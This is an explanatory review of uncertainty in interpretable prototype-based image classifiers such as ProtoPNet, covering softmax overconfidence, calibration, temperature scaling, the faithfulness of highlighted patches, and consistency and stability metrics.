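# Explanation uncertainty in prototype networks and other models built to be interpretable

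## How does a prototype network reach and explain a decision?

A prototype network is a neural network that classifies an input by comparing it with prototypes, which are typical examples it learned during training. A network for identifying birds might have one prototype for the red head of a woodpecker and another for the pale wing bars of a sparrow. The network scores how closely a new photograph matches each prototype and adds up the scores for each species. These scores also serve as the explanation. The user sees the photograph, the prototype and a number for how alike they are.

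Researchers call such models interpretable by design, in contrast with post-hoc methods, which fit an explanation to the behaviour of a finished network. Most prototype networks handle images, though versions exist for text, sound, graphs and time series. Medicine is a frequent application. *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (Nauta and Seifert, 2023) lists models for X-rays, mammograms, MRI scans and CT scans.

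A radiologist who reads that a shadow resembles a known tumour needs to know how far to rely on the resemblance, and a similarity score does not show this. Explanation uncertainty is doubt about which prototypes match, how well they match, where in the image they match, and whether the matches account for the decision. It can be large even when the predicted class is right, since a network can identify a bird correctly while displaying a match that had little effect on the result.

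### ProtoPNet, step by step

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018; published at a conference in 2019) introduced ProtoPNet, short for prototypical part network. Most later designs modify it. ProtoPNet is a part-prototype network: its prototypes stand for parts of an image, such as a beak, rather than whole images. Its main test used photographs of 200 bird species.

An encoder, which is an ordinary convolutional image network, first turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a 7 by 7 grid of vectors, each with 128, 256 or 512 numbers. Each of the 49 vectors represents a patch of the photograph, and the space they lie in is called the latent space. A prototype is a vector of the same length. Chen and colleagues gave every species ten prototypes, for a total of 2,000.

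Next, the network measures the squared distance D between every patch vector and every prototype, some 98,000 distances for a single photograph. It converts each distance into a similarity score:

similarity = log((D + 1) / (D + ε))

The constant ε is a very small number that keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. With ε = 0.0001 and the natural logarithm, the formula gives these values:

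| Squared distance D | Similarity score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.21 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 0.1 | 2.40 |
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.10 |

In the row for D = 0.1, the numerator is 1.1 and the denominator is 0.1001, so the ratio is about 10.99 and its logarithm is 2.40. At D = 1 the ratio is almost exactly 2 and the score drops to 0.69. The score changes quickly with distance near the prototype and slowly far away from it. It also has no unit that a user could interpret. It is not a probability, and the formula does not link it to how often matches of that strength are correct.

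For each prototype, the network then keeps only the highest of the 49 scores. In one example from Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow scores 3.954 against a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 against the head of a Brewer's sparrow. Because the network keeps the maximum, every prototype has a best-matching patch in every photograph. If a branch hides the wing, the wing prototype still has a best match somewhere, but with a lower score.

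The network combines the retained scores in a weighted sum for each class. Training begins with a weight of 1 between a prototype and its own class and −0.5 between it and every other class. A final training stage pushes the negative weights towards zero, so that evidence against one species plays little part in choosing another. In the published example of a red-bellied woodpecker, a head match score of 6.499 and a wing match score of 4.392 both go into the woodpecker's weighted sum.

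Finally, the softmax function turns the class totals into positive numbers that add up to one. It raises the constant e to the power of each total and divides each result by their sum. The largest number is the classification confidence, the probability that the model assigns to its predicted class. Suppose the network had only the two sparrow-head prototypes above, each with a weight of 1. Softmax would then give the clay-colored sparrow about 92 per cent. Softmax confidence can mislead, partly because it depends only on the gaps between totals, so this figure would be the same if both matches were much weaker but their totals still differed by 2.5.

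The first stage of training adjusts the encoder and the prototypes together. It penalises wrong classifications, pulls at least one patch of each training image towards a prototype of the right class, and pushes patches away from the prototypes of other classes. The resulting prototypes are points in latent space with no corresponding image. ProtoPNet therefore projects them, replacing each prototype with the nearest patch vector from a training image of the same class. The network can then show the user the image patch that each prototype encodes.

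Moving the prototypes could change predictions. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct prediction stays the same if the prototypes move only a little and the totals of the top two classes are far enough apart. With ten prototypes per class, their bound requires a gap of about 14, which means softmax already favours the top class over the runner-up by a million to one. The theorem doesn't cover smaller gaps, where a user would most want assurance.

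To show where a match lies, the software enlarges the 7 by 7 map of similarity scores to the size of the photograph and draws the smallest rectangle that contains the top 5 per cent of values (Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues, 2023, *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*). The rectangle does not affect the classification. According to Nauta and Seifert, this translation from vectors into pictures is the only part of the explanation that the design does not guarantee to be faithful.

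Adding a prototype layer reduces accuracy only slightly, if at all. On cropped bird photographs, ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same encoders without the layer, and with two of the six encoders it was slightly more accurate.

### Other models built to be transparent

ProtoPNet's direct predecessor is a network that Oscar Li, Chaofan Chen and others published in 2018, in which each prototype represents a whole image. An encoder turns the input into a vector in latent space, and the classifier works from that vector's distances to the prototypes. A second network, the decoder, translates each prototype from latent space back into an image that a person can look at, so the prototypes don't need to be projected onto training images. Chen and colleagues report that the decoder fails to produce realistic prototypes for natural photographs. Li, Rudolf and colleagues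 (2025) point out in *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* that comparing whole images also limits performance, because a single prototype has to represent everything in the picture. The design suits signals that have no obvious parts, and researchers still use it for time series such as heartbeat recordings.

ProtoTree, which Nauta and colleagues published in 2021, keeps the part prototypes of ProtoPNet but replaces the weighted sum with a decision tree. Each branching point holds one prototype and tests whether the image contains it. The results determine a path to a leaf, which holds a probability for each class. The explanation for an image is the list of parts found present or absent along this path. Classes share prototypes, so the tree needs roughly a tenth as many as ProtoPNet. However, prototypes near the top are used for many classes, and people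 can find it hard to tell what they represent.

Concept bottleneck models, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues named in 2020, are also built to be interpretable. They first predict concepts that people have named in advance, such as "striped wing" or "hooked beak", and then predict the class from those concepts alone. Training usually requires someone to label the concepts in each image, which is expensive, whereas ProtoPNet needs only the species name for each photograph. But the concepts have agreed meanings, so an expert who sees that the model has wrongly predicted "striped wing" can correct that entry and let the model recompute the class. A prototype comes with an example picture but no name, so the user has to guess whether the match concerns colour, shape or texture.

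In few-shot learning, a model must recognise a class from a handful of examples. The "prototypical networks" used there share the name and also measure distances to a typical vector, but their designers did not build them to explain anything.

### What "uncertain" can mean

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity or noise in the input. A photograph taken from far away may blur the wing bars that distinguish two species of sparrow. More training photographs would not help, because the information is missing from this one.

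Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. If the training set shows a gull species only in adult plumage, the network has little basis for classifying a brown juvenile, even in a sharp photograph. Adding photographs of juveniles to the training set would reduce this uncertainty.

An out-of-distribution input is unlike the data the model trained on. For a bird classifier, a photograph of a car is an obvious case. A bird whose species is not among the 200 in the training set is a harder case, because its head and wings may resemble several prototypes fairly well.

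These terms apply to the explanation as well as to the class. Blur can make it unclear whether a wing matches a prototype, and a network trained only on heads in profile has a poor basis for comparing one from the front. The explanation and the class can also differ in how uncertain they are. A photograph may leave no doubt about the species, because the head is unmistakable, while the wing is about equally likely to match its prototype or not.

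A network is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it should name the right species in about 80 per cent of the photographs to which it assigns 80 per cent confidence. Anyone with labelled photographs can check this for classification confidence, and anyone with labelled concepts can check it for the concept predictions of a concept bottleneck model. Prototype matches are harder to check because the usual training data contain no labels for whether a given patch matches a given prototype. Checking whether similarity scores are calibrated would first require deciding what counts as a correct match.

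### Three kinds of confidence

The clearest separation of these questions comes from Nauta and Seifert. Their framework takes its name from twelve properties of a good explanation, all of which begin with "Co": correctness, completeness, compactness and so on. Confidence is one of the twelve, and it concerns whether an explanation includes probability information and whether that information is accurate. They recommend that evaluators keep three things apart:

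- classification confidence, or how sure the model is of the predicted class;
- explanation confidence, or how sure one can be of the procedure that generates the explanation, for example the similarity calculation or the drawing of the highlighted patch;
- out-of-distribution detection confidence, which concerns whether the model's output reveals that an input is unfamiliar.

They name two tests for confidence estimates in general, without assigning one to each kind. The simpler test compares the estimates with random values. If random numbers separate good cases from bad ones just as well, the model's own confidence numbers carry no information. The other test checks whether the estimates correlate with the effect of deleting features. An evaluator removes pieces of the image, records how much the output changes, and checks whether the reported confidence rises and falls with that change.

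When testing a part-prototype network by deletion, the evaluator should remove every patch that resembles the prototype strongly enough. Nauta and Seifert give the example of a prototype for a car tyre, where the network will still detect the other three tyres if only one is masked. Masking can also produce images unlike anything in the training data, and the test then measures the network's reaction to unfamiliar images as well as the quality of the confidence estimate.

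Existing models fared unevenly against this scheme in 2023. Most reported classification confidence using softmax. PIP-Net, a later part-prototype network by Nauta and colleagues, instead gives raw scores and is designed to keep them near zero for unfamiliar images. Nauta and Seifert hypothesised that most other part-prototype models would be overconfident on such images, but left others to test this. They saw a particular problem in ProtoTree, where an image with no detected prototypes always ends up in the left-most leaf and receives whatever class that leaf favours. As a quick fix, they suggested leaving that leaf untrained so that the model abstains from predicting.

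Two specialists proposed explicit explanation confidence in their paper, based on a gap they noticed in the literature rather than on an experiment. They thought similarity scores might contain information about the model's uncertainty, and called for research into whether a model could report a separate confidence value for its explanation.

Later evaluations have done little to fill this gap. *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (2024) proposes a framework for judging mammography prototypes that covers coherence and compactness, two of the twelve properties, but not confidence. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) builds directly on the Co-12 account and uses 22 metrics, 13 of them new, to compare ProtoPNet, PIP-Net and a third model, ProtoPool. These metrics address five of the properties, but again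 not confidence.

Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *From Confusion to Clarity*, include a confidence metric in ProtoScore, their benchmark for prototype models. They acknowledge that classification confidence and explanation confidence differ but treat them as the same, reasoning that the nearest prototype determines the class. The metric averages the distance from each data point to its nearest prototype and converts the result into a number between 0 and 1, with shorter distances giving higher values.

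This is not explanation confidence in Nauta and Seifert's sense. ProtoPNet adds up many similarity scores, so the nearest prototype does not decide the class. An average over a dataset also describes the model overall, so it cannot show a user that a particular match is doubtful. In the benchmark's results for five versions of one method trained on heartbeat recordings, the version with the lowest validation error received a confidence of 0.60, while the one with the highest error received 0.67. Five models are too few to establish a pattern, but a measure that can be higher for a model with higher error is not a safe guide to reliability.

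*This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), the broadest recent survey, reviews 53 papers on part-prototype models from 2019 to 2025. It sorts the open problems into four groups: the prototypes themselves, methodology, generalisation, and safety and practical use. It still lists overconfidence on out-of-distribution data as a problem that standard benchmarks fail to test. It also has no separate category for explanation confidence, even though Seifert co-wrote both this survey and the Co-12 paper.

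Some methods go beyond a survey's categories, which reflect what a field discusses. Of the 14 prototype models that Li and colleagues tabulate, two (ProtoGMM and MGProto) describe each prototype as a probability distribution, so a match has a likelihood instead of just a distance.

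## Why does the network's confidence score mislead?

A user can follow every step of a prototype network's calculation, from the distances to the class totals, and still get a confidence score that is far too high. The calculation shows how the network arrived at the score, but not how often predictions with that score are correct.

### Close matches and distant ones

As in the sparrow example, softmax uses only the gaps between class totals and discards how good the matches were. This is easiest to see in a network with one prototype per class that applies softmax directly to the negative squared distances. *Uncertainty-Aware Explanations Through Probabilistic Self-Explainable Neural Networks* (Vadillo, Santana and colleagues, 2024) uses a final layer of this kind.

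Suppose an input lies at a squared distance of 1 from the prototype of class A and 3 from the prototype of class B. The confidence in A is:

e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e⁻³) = 1 / (1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.88

An input far from both prototypes, and so unlike either class, might have squared distances of 100 and 110. The gap is then 10 instead of 2, and the confidence in A rises to 1 / (1 + e⁻¹⁰), or about 0.99995, even though the unsquared distances, 10 and roughly 10.5, differ by only 5 per cent.

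Squaring the distances makes the problem worse as an input moves away from the prototypes. Suppose the two prototypes are 2 units apart and the input moves away from A in the direction opposite to B. At a distance t from A, the gap between the squared distances is (t + 2)² − t² = 4t + 4. The confidence in A is therefore 98 per cent at A and keeps rising as the input becomes less like A.

The discarded distance helps to predict mistakes. Vadillo and colleagues used a network whose prototypes are probability distributions to find test images that lay further from the nearest class's prototypes than 99 per cent of that class's training images. They then checked how often a conventional network with fixed prototypes misclassified these images. About 3 per cent of the handwritten digits were this distant, and the conventional network got 24 per cent of them wrong, against 0.5 per cent of the rest.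 The error rates were 40 and 7 per cent for pictures of clothing, and 51 and 4 per cent for handwritten Japanese characters. Error rates alone do not measure how confident the conventional network was about the distant images.

However, unfamiliar inputs do not always land far from every prototype. Orglmeister, Bochinski and colleagues (2025), in *Enclosing Prototypical Variational Autoencoder for Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also apply softmax to squared distances, after dividing them by 4. They trained their network on photographs of ten kinds of object and tested it on images from a different collection. Most unfamiliar images landed between the prototypes of different classes. An input halfway between two prototypes is about equally far from both, so softmax gives it low confidence. In their experiments, softmax confidence was a better sign of unfamiliarity than distance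 to the nearest prototype.

*Improving Explainability of Softmax Classifiers Using a Prototype-Based Joint Embedding Method* (2024) gives evidence for using distance. Its model, which uses the distance to the centre of a class, separated handwritten digits from pictures of clothing better than a standard network did. The better measure therefore depends partly on where the encoder places unfamiliar inputs, and a user cannot see this from the confidence score.

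### The same evidence counted many times

ProtoPNet becomes less confident far from its prototypes, because its logarithmic similarity score approaches zero there. At squared distances of 100 and 110, the scores are about 0.010 and 0.009. Even with ten prototypes per class, the network would give each of two classes about 50 per cent. ProtoPNet can instead become overconfident closer to its prototypes, where it adds up many similarity scores.

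Suppose each of class A's ten prototypes has a best match at D = 0.1, and each of class B's ten has one at D = 0.2. Both sets of matches are fairly good, and A's are slightly better. With the weights that ProtoPNet has at the start of training, the totals are:

| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity score of each of the class's prototypes | 2.397 | 1.791 |
| The class's own ten prototypes, weight 1 | 23.97 | 17.91 |
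| The other class's ten prototypes, weight −0.5 | −8.96 | −11.98 |
| Class total | 15.01 | 5.93 |

The gap is about 9.1, which softmax turns into a confidence of 99.99 per cent for class A. With one prototype per class and the same distances, the gap would be 0.91 and the confidence would be 71 per cent. Even if the final stage of training reduced the negative weights to zero, the gap would still be 6.1 and the confidence 99.8 per cent.

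Adding scores before softmax multiplies the odds. Each pair of prototypes in the example multiplies the odds in favour of A by about 2.5, so ten pairs bring them to roughly 8,800 to 1. This would be reasonable if the ten matches were independent evidence, such as if the head, wing, tail and seven other parts each slightly favoured A. But if all ten prototypes represent the same patch of red feathers, the network has counted one observation ten times.

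Such repetition is common in ProtoPNet. Nauta and Seifert cite a count of more than 200 prototypes that are identical or look alike. *Pseudo-class part prototype networks for interpretable breast cancer classification* describes a more extreme case, in which ProtoPNet learned to distinguish benign from malignant tissue in microscope images. Only two of the ten prototypes in each class were unique, and the other eight were duplicates. Accuracy was about 85 per cent with one, two or ten prototypes per class, so the extra prototypes did not improve the decisions, but they still added terms to the class totals. In the worked example, counting only two prototypes per class would reduce the confidence from 99.99 to 86 per cent.

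Training could correct for duplicates by reducing their weights. But the usual training loss keeps falling as the gap between the right class and the others widens, even after the network classifies every training image correctly. This rewards larger weights. In *CaliDent-Net*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute the overconfidence of ordinary classifiers to this growth. They limit it in their own prototype network by using cosine similarity, which stays between −1 and 1.

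### One best patch and one trained network

Because ProtoPNet keeps only each prototype's best score, a patch of bark that happens to resemble a beak in latent space contributes as much to the class total as a real beak would. Searching the whole image makes such accidental matches more likely, and the network does not adjust its scores for the number of patches searched. Suppose each patch has a 1 per cent chance of strongly resembling a given prototype by accident. If the patches were independent, the chance of at least one such match among the 49 patches would be 1 − 0.99⁴⁹, or about 39 per cent. Neighbouring patches share much of their content, so the real figure would be lower, but still above the 1 per cent for a single patch.

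ProtoPool, one of the models that Schlinge and colleagues evaluated, subtracts a prototype's average score over all patches from its highest score. This reduces the influence of prototypes that match almost everywhere, such as one that responds to plain background, but it does little about a single accidental match. If one patch scores 4.61 and the other 48 score 0.10, the average is 0.19 and the prototype's final score is still 4.42.

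A user also normally has only one trained network. Its prototypes and weights are fixed after training, so the same photograph always produces the same confidence. Training again from a different random starting point could produce other prototypes and perhaps another answer. For example, two equally accurate networks of the simple squared-distance kind could disagree about a photograph. Suppose the first computes squared distances of 1 to class A and 3 to class B, and the second computes 3 and 1. Each gives 88 per cent confidence, but to opposite classes, and the average for each class is 50 per cent. Someone who has only the first network sees 88 per cent for A and no sign of the disagreement.

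Vadillo and colleagues make the same point by distinguishing the two kinds of uncertainty. Fixed prototypes can express aleatoric uncertainty, for instance when an ambiguous digit lies about equally close to the prototypes for 4 and 9, but not epistemic uncertainty, which requires considering other values the prototypes might have taken.

### Measured calibration of prototype networks

These examples show what the formulas allow, not how often it happens. Expected calibration error is the usual measure of the gap between confidence and accuracy. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) defines it as the average difference between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions sorted by confidence, weighted by group size. A perfectly calibrated network would score zero. Suppose 600 of 1,000 predictions have an average confidence of 97 per cent and an accuracy of 90 per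 cent, and the other 400 have an average confidence of 65 per cent and an accuracy of 60 per cent. The error is 0.6 × 0.07 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.062.

Recent measurements of calibration error on images are much lower than the worked examples might suggest. *Interpretable Computer Vision for Defect Detection in X-ray Tomography* (2026) compares an ordinary image network with a prototype-based version on scans of ceramic composites for aerospace. The calibration error was 0.024 for the ordinary network and 0.027 for the prototype version, so the prototypes made little difference. Both errors were measured after a correction called temperature scaling, so they do not measure how overconfident the networks were before it.

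Miao and colleagues classified dental X-rays into four categories and report that replacing the ordinary final layer with one cosine prototype per category reduced calibration error from 0.046 to 0.029. The evidence is weak because the test set had only 191 images, and another table in the same paper gives 0.022 for what appears to be the same configuration. The published settings also do not fit the results. The paper divides cosine similarities by 10 before softmax, which limits confidence to about 29 per cent with four categories. At that limit, a network that is right more than 90 per cent of the time would have a calibration error above 0.6.

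*Mochi* (2026), which concerns few-shot learning on graphs, tested softmax over prototypes on artificial data and found much larger errors. When the data lay off-centre in latent space, the error was 0.44. When some prototypes were much longer vectors than others, the network favoured their classes even for inputs from other classes. The error was then 0.12, compared with 0.001 for an ordinary linear classifier on the same data. The experiment was designed to expose these weaknesses, so its figures are not estimates for image networks, but they show that the arrangement of prototypes in latent space can cause miscalibration by itself.

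### What temperature scaling repairs

Temperature scaling can reduce overconfidence after training. It divides every class total by the same number, the temperature T, before softmax. An engineer chooses T using labelled data that the network did not train on. A temperature above 1 reduces confidence but keeps the classes in the same order, so accuracy does not change. In the ProtoPNet example, T = 10 would reduce the gap from 9.1 to 0.91 and the confidence from 99.99 to 71 per cent, the same as if the network had counted one prototype per class.

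Temperature scaling often works well on familiar data. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) summarises research on cervical cell images in which it cut expected calibration error by 85 to 95 per cent for every network design tested, though none of these was a prototype network. Miao and colleagues credit it with reducing their network's calibration error from 0.019 to 0.013, but accuracy also rose from 95.8 to 96.4 per cent between the two versions. Temperature scaling cannot change accuracy, so the versions must have differed in some other way too.

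Temperature scaling can also fail on fairly ordinary data. *Improved Trainable Calibration Method for Neural Networks on Medical Imaging Classification* (2020) found that it increased the calibration error of three out of four networks on one of its four medical datasets. A temperature chosen using one sample may not suit another.

A single temperature also cannot correct errors that differ from one image or class to another. Setting T = 10 corrects for the repetition when all ten prototypes are copies, but makes the network underconfident on images where they match ten different parts. In the *Mochi* experiment with unequal prototypes, temperature scaling reduced the error only from 0.12 to about 0.08, because dividing all the totals by the same number does not remove a bias toward particular classes.

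Distant inputs remain a problem for the same reason. With a temperature of T = 4, squared distances of 1 and 3 give a confidence of 62 per cent, while 100 and 110 give 92 per cent. The network still assigns the higher confidence to the input that is far from every prototype. Raising the temperature to about 25 would lower the distant input's confidence to 60 per cent, but it would also lower the close input's to 52 per cent.

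More moderate changes in the data can also cause large errors. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) studies calibration when test images differ in kind from training images. For a small network tested on photographs of house numbers, the calibration error averaged over all classes was 15.8 per cent without correction. An existing method designed for such changes reduced it only to 12.7 per cent, while the paper's method reduced it to 5.9 per cent.

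Even on familiar data, low calibration error does not show whether the more confident predictions are more often right, as *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* points out. A network that gives every photograph 80 per cent confidence and is right about 80 per cent of them has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence cannot help anyone decide which photographs to check.

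Temperature scaling also leaves the explanation unchanged, because it acts after the network has computed the similarity scores. In ProtoPNet's woodpecker example, the head match would keep its score of 6.499 at any temperature, and the software would highlight the same part of the photograph. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) concludes that common prototype explanations can mislead users about what determined a decision, and a better calibrated class probability would not correct those explanations.

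## Does the highlighted match mean what it seems to mean?

When a prototype network draws a box around a woodpecker's head to show what it matched to a prototype, the box may leave out pixels that affected the comparison. The similarity score, such as 6.499, may depend on details that no person would notice, and a slight change to the photograph may move the match or alter its score. A user who sees the box, a picture of the prototype and the score will nonetheless assume that the score measures how much the contents of the box look like the prototype.

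### What the box leaves out

Each of the 49 vectors in ProtoPNet's grid can usually be influenced by an area of the photograph much larger than the 32-pixel-wide tile it seems to describe. This area is called the vector's receptive field. A convolutional network computes each value from a small neighbourhood in the layer below, often 3 by 3. After one such layer a value depends on 3 by 3 pixels, and after two layers on 5 by 5. Layers that shrink the image make the receptive field grow faster, and in a deep network it can cover the whole photograph.

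Carmichael and colleagues report that most encoders in earlier part-prototype networks have an average receptive field of 100 per cent of the image. The smallest, in VGG19, is about 70 per cent. A vector at the top left of the grid can therefore depend on pixels at the bottom right of the image.

The usual drawing method enlarges the similarity map and boxes its highest values, which assumes that each position in the grid corresponds to the same position in the photograph. The method does not depend on the encoder, so it would draw the box the same way even if a layer had swapped the grid's rows and columns. Enlargement also gives every pixel its own value, which suggests more precision than the grid's 49 scores can provide. If several separate places have nearly equal high scores, the box stretches to include them all.

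In *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023), Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues tested these drawings for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree on photographs of birds and cars. They compared enlargement with two methods that trace a similarity score back to individual pixels. SmoothGrad calculates how strongly the score responds to each pixel and averages the results over several noisy copies of the image. Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP), which Gautam and colleagues developed for prototype networks, passes the score backwards through the layers and divides it among the values that produced it.

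Xu-Darme and colleagues removed the most strongly highlighted pixels and recorded how much the similarity score changed. If the highlighted pixels are the ones that influence the score, removing them should change it sharply. They removed at most 2 per cent of each image, to avoid testing the network on pictures unlike its training data. SmoothGrad and PRP identified the influential pixels better than enlargement did.

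The bird photographs come with outlines of the birds, so Xu-Darme and colleagues could also measure how much of each highlighted patch lay on the bird. Enlargement often placed patches on the background, so the networks appeared to rely on it. The more faithful methods largely removed this impression. In one example, ProtoTree seems to compare two tree branches, but the bird also contributed to the match.

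Gautam and colleagues found that ProtoPNet's imprecise drawings can also hide a network's reliance on an irrelevant mark, such as a watermark that appears mostly in photographs of one class. A box's position on the bird or the background therefore does not prove whether the network is biased.

A sharper heatmap is not always easier to interpret. In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues applied PRP to a prototype that appeared to show the back of a red-breasted merganser's head, but PRP highlighted the beak. In most of their samples, PRP tended to highlight nearby edges, which left the relevant part unclear.

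### Limiting the receptive field

Carmichael and colleagues changed both the network and the way it highlights matches. Their model, PixPNet, takes its vectors from encoders and layers chosen for their smaller receptive fields. An algorithm calculates exactly which pixels can influence each vector, and the software highlights that whole region. Where regions overlap, each pixel receives the highest similarity score among the vectors it can influence.

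The test for each drawing started with an image of random pixels and restored the original pixels in the drawing's order of importance. The table shows the percentage of pixels that had to be restored before the similarity score returned to its original value (lower is better).

| Encoder | Average receptive field | Enlarged map | PRP | Exact receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13, cut short | 9.7 | 84.1 | not tested | 13.0 |
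| ResNet18, cut short | 15.4 | 96.8 | 25.4 | 4.1 |
| ResNet50, cut short | 69.8 | 97.8 | 100.0 | 72.8 |

The exact method did best with all three encoders. PRP was much better than enlargement on ResNet18 but slightly worse on ResNet50, so its advantage in Xu-Darme and colleagues' test may not extend to every encoder. The two tests also measure different things. Restoring pixels to a random image makes the network process images unlike its training data for much of the test, a situation Xu-Darme and colleagues deliberately avoided.

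PixPNet was less accurate with smaller receptive fields. On uncropped bird photographs, its accuracy was 75.3 per cent when the receptive field covered 9.7 per cent of the image, 79.8 per cent when it covered 52.5 per cent, and 81.8 per cent when it covered the whole image. These versions use different encoders, so the receptive field may not account for the whole difference. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a receptive field of 9.7 per cent has about the area of a square 70 pixels wide, small enough to isolate a bird's head in many pictures.

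The guarantee is only that pixels outside the region cannot have affected the vector, but the region does not show which pixels inside it mattered. With a receptive field of 52.5 per cent, an accurately drawn region covers about half the photograph.

### Similar to the network, different to the eye

Even a correctly placed box doesn't show which features made the two patches match. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, argue that ProtoPNet's explanations make sense only if patches that look alike to people are close in latent space, and vice versa. They tested both directions on bird photographs, using ProtoPNets with three encoders.

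To find patches that are close in latent space but look different, the researchers started with a correctly classified photograph in which a head prototype matched the bird's head. They then searched for small pixel changes that would lower the similarity at the head and raise it elsewhere, such as at the stomach. The search took 40 steps and could change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, a difference a person can barely see. In one published example, the head prototype ended up matching the stomach more strongly than it had matched the head.

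The network still classified every altered photograph correctly, so someone who monitored only the predictions would not have noticed that the explanation had become absurd. The noise came from a search for patterns that would mislead the network, and ordinary camera noise is unlikely to have the same pattern. The experiment shows that such failures are possible, but not how often they occur in normal use.

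The other experiment is closer to everyday conditions. JPEG compression shrinks image files and leaves faint traces. Hoffmann and colleagues chose 100 of the 200 bird species at random, heavily compressed their images, and trained ProtoPNet on the compressed images together with the uncompressed images of the other species. They then took compressed test images that the network had classified correctly and gave it the uncompressed originals. The two versions look almost the same to a person, but the similarity scores of the best-matching prototypes fell sharply, and accuracy also fell.

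The network had evidently learned to use compression traces as a clue to the species. Its explanations showed birds' heads and wings, with no sign that the traces mattered. The same could happen in medicine if one hospital supplied most of the images of a disease and its scanner left a characteristic pattern. A radiologist would see a convincing match between two shadows, but part of the score would come from the scanner's pattern.

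Hoffmann and colleagues report that training on altered images makes the matches more robust but reduces accuracy. Xu-Darme and colleagues describe a method by Nauta and colleagues that is meant to show what a match is based on. It changes the hue, saturation, contrast, shape or texture of an image and records how each prototype's similarity score responds. If a wing match scores 4.4 on the original image, 1.5 after the hue changes and 4.3 after the shape changes, a caption could tell the user that the match depends mainly on colour. Because the changes affect the whole image, the result does not depend on where the software draws the box. But the method tests only the properties chosen in advance, and testing colour and shape would not reveal whether a match depends on compression traces.

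Ma and colleagues instead show several training patches for each prototype, according to Schlinge and colleagues. Red heads of different shapes, for example, would suggest that the prototype stands for a colour.

Prototypes can also support named attributes. In *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025) built a concept bottleneck model on top of their prototypes and tested it with an existing score for whether the evidence for a concept comes from the relevant part of the image. Their model scored 47.0 per cent, compared with 15.6 per cent for an ordinary concept bottleneck model with the same encoder, though its accuracy was lower, at 88.2 against 90.1 per cent. These scores suggest that the evidence for a match often comes from somewhere other than the part its name refers to, such as the wing in "red wing".

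### Does a prototype stay on the same body part?

One convincing match does not establish what a prototype represents. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues describe a rusty blackbird prototype that shows the bird's neck. In the closest test images, the region that best matched the prototype varied between the eyes, the beak and the neck.

Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, introduced two scores that measure this kind of drift. They used CUB-200-2011, the standard collection of photographs of 200 bird species, in which annotators marked the positions of 15 body parts. For each prototype and photograph, they enlarged the similarity map, drew a 72-by-72-pixel box around its highest point and listed the marked parts inside the box.

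The consistency score is the percentage of prototypes that land on the same body part across different images. A prototype counts as consistent if any one body part falls inside its box in at least 80 per cent of the test images of its species. For a species with 30 test images, a prototype that covers the beak in at least 24 of them is consistent.

The stability score measures whether a prototype stays on the same part when the image changes slightly. Huang and colleagues add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each test image and again list the parts in the box. A match is stable only if the list does not change. The score is the percentage of stable matches, averaged over all prototypes.

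Across five encoders, ProtoPNet's consistency ranged from 15.1 to 31.6 per cent and its stability from 53.8 to 60.4 per cent. Most of its prototypes therefore did not represent a fixed body part, and noise changed the parts in the box in roughly two out of five matches.

Huang and colleagues trace some of the inconsistency to the way classes compete during training. A chipping sparrow prototype may learn to match the wing, but training also penalises it for matching the nearly identical wing of a field sparrow. In their model, each prototype contributes only to its own class. They also train the deep layers to preserve the spatial pattern of the shallow layers, where each vector depends mainly on a small area of the image.

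The table compares results on the bird photographs, all given as percentages. The upper four rows come from Huang and colleagues' tests with DenseNet-161, a convolutional encoder. The lower four come from Zhu and colleagues' tests with DINOv2, a newer encoder trained on a large collection of unlabelled images. TesNet is a part-prototype network trained to make prototypes of the same class differ.

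| Model | Encoder | Consistency | Stability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | DenseNet-161 | 18.8 | 28.9 | 72.4 |
| ProtoPNet | DenseNet-161 | 21.2 | 58.2 | 80.1 |
| TesNet | DenseNet-161 | 62.2 | 67.5 | 84.6 |
| Model of Huang and colleagues | DenseNet-161 | 72.0 | 71.8 | 86.5 |
| ProtoPNet | DINOv2 | 1.3 | 63.8 | 88.2 |
| TesNet | DINOv2 | 58.6 | 74.6 | 90.4 |
| Model of Huang and colleagues | DINOv2 | 67.8 | 74.4 | 90.1 |
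| Model of Zhu and colleagues | DINOv2 | 66.4 | 83.0 | 90.8 |

Zhu and colleagues' model groups similar patches from each species and uses the average of each group as a prototype. It is about as consistent as Huang and colleagues' model and more stable, but about a third of its prototypes do not stay on one part.

In their own tests, Huang and colleagues found that more accurate networks generally had more consistent and stable prototypes. The DINOv2 results are an exception. With this newer encoder, ProtoPNet was 8 percentage points more accurate than with DenseNet-161, but almost none of its prototypes were consistent. In Zhu and colleagues' examples, its strongest matches were mostly outside the bird. DINOv2 may supply enough information to identify the species from almost any position in the grid, in which case training would do little to tie the prototypes to particular parts. ProtoPNet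 was also designed for convolutional encoders, and better settings might improve these figures.

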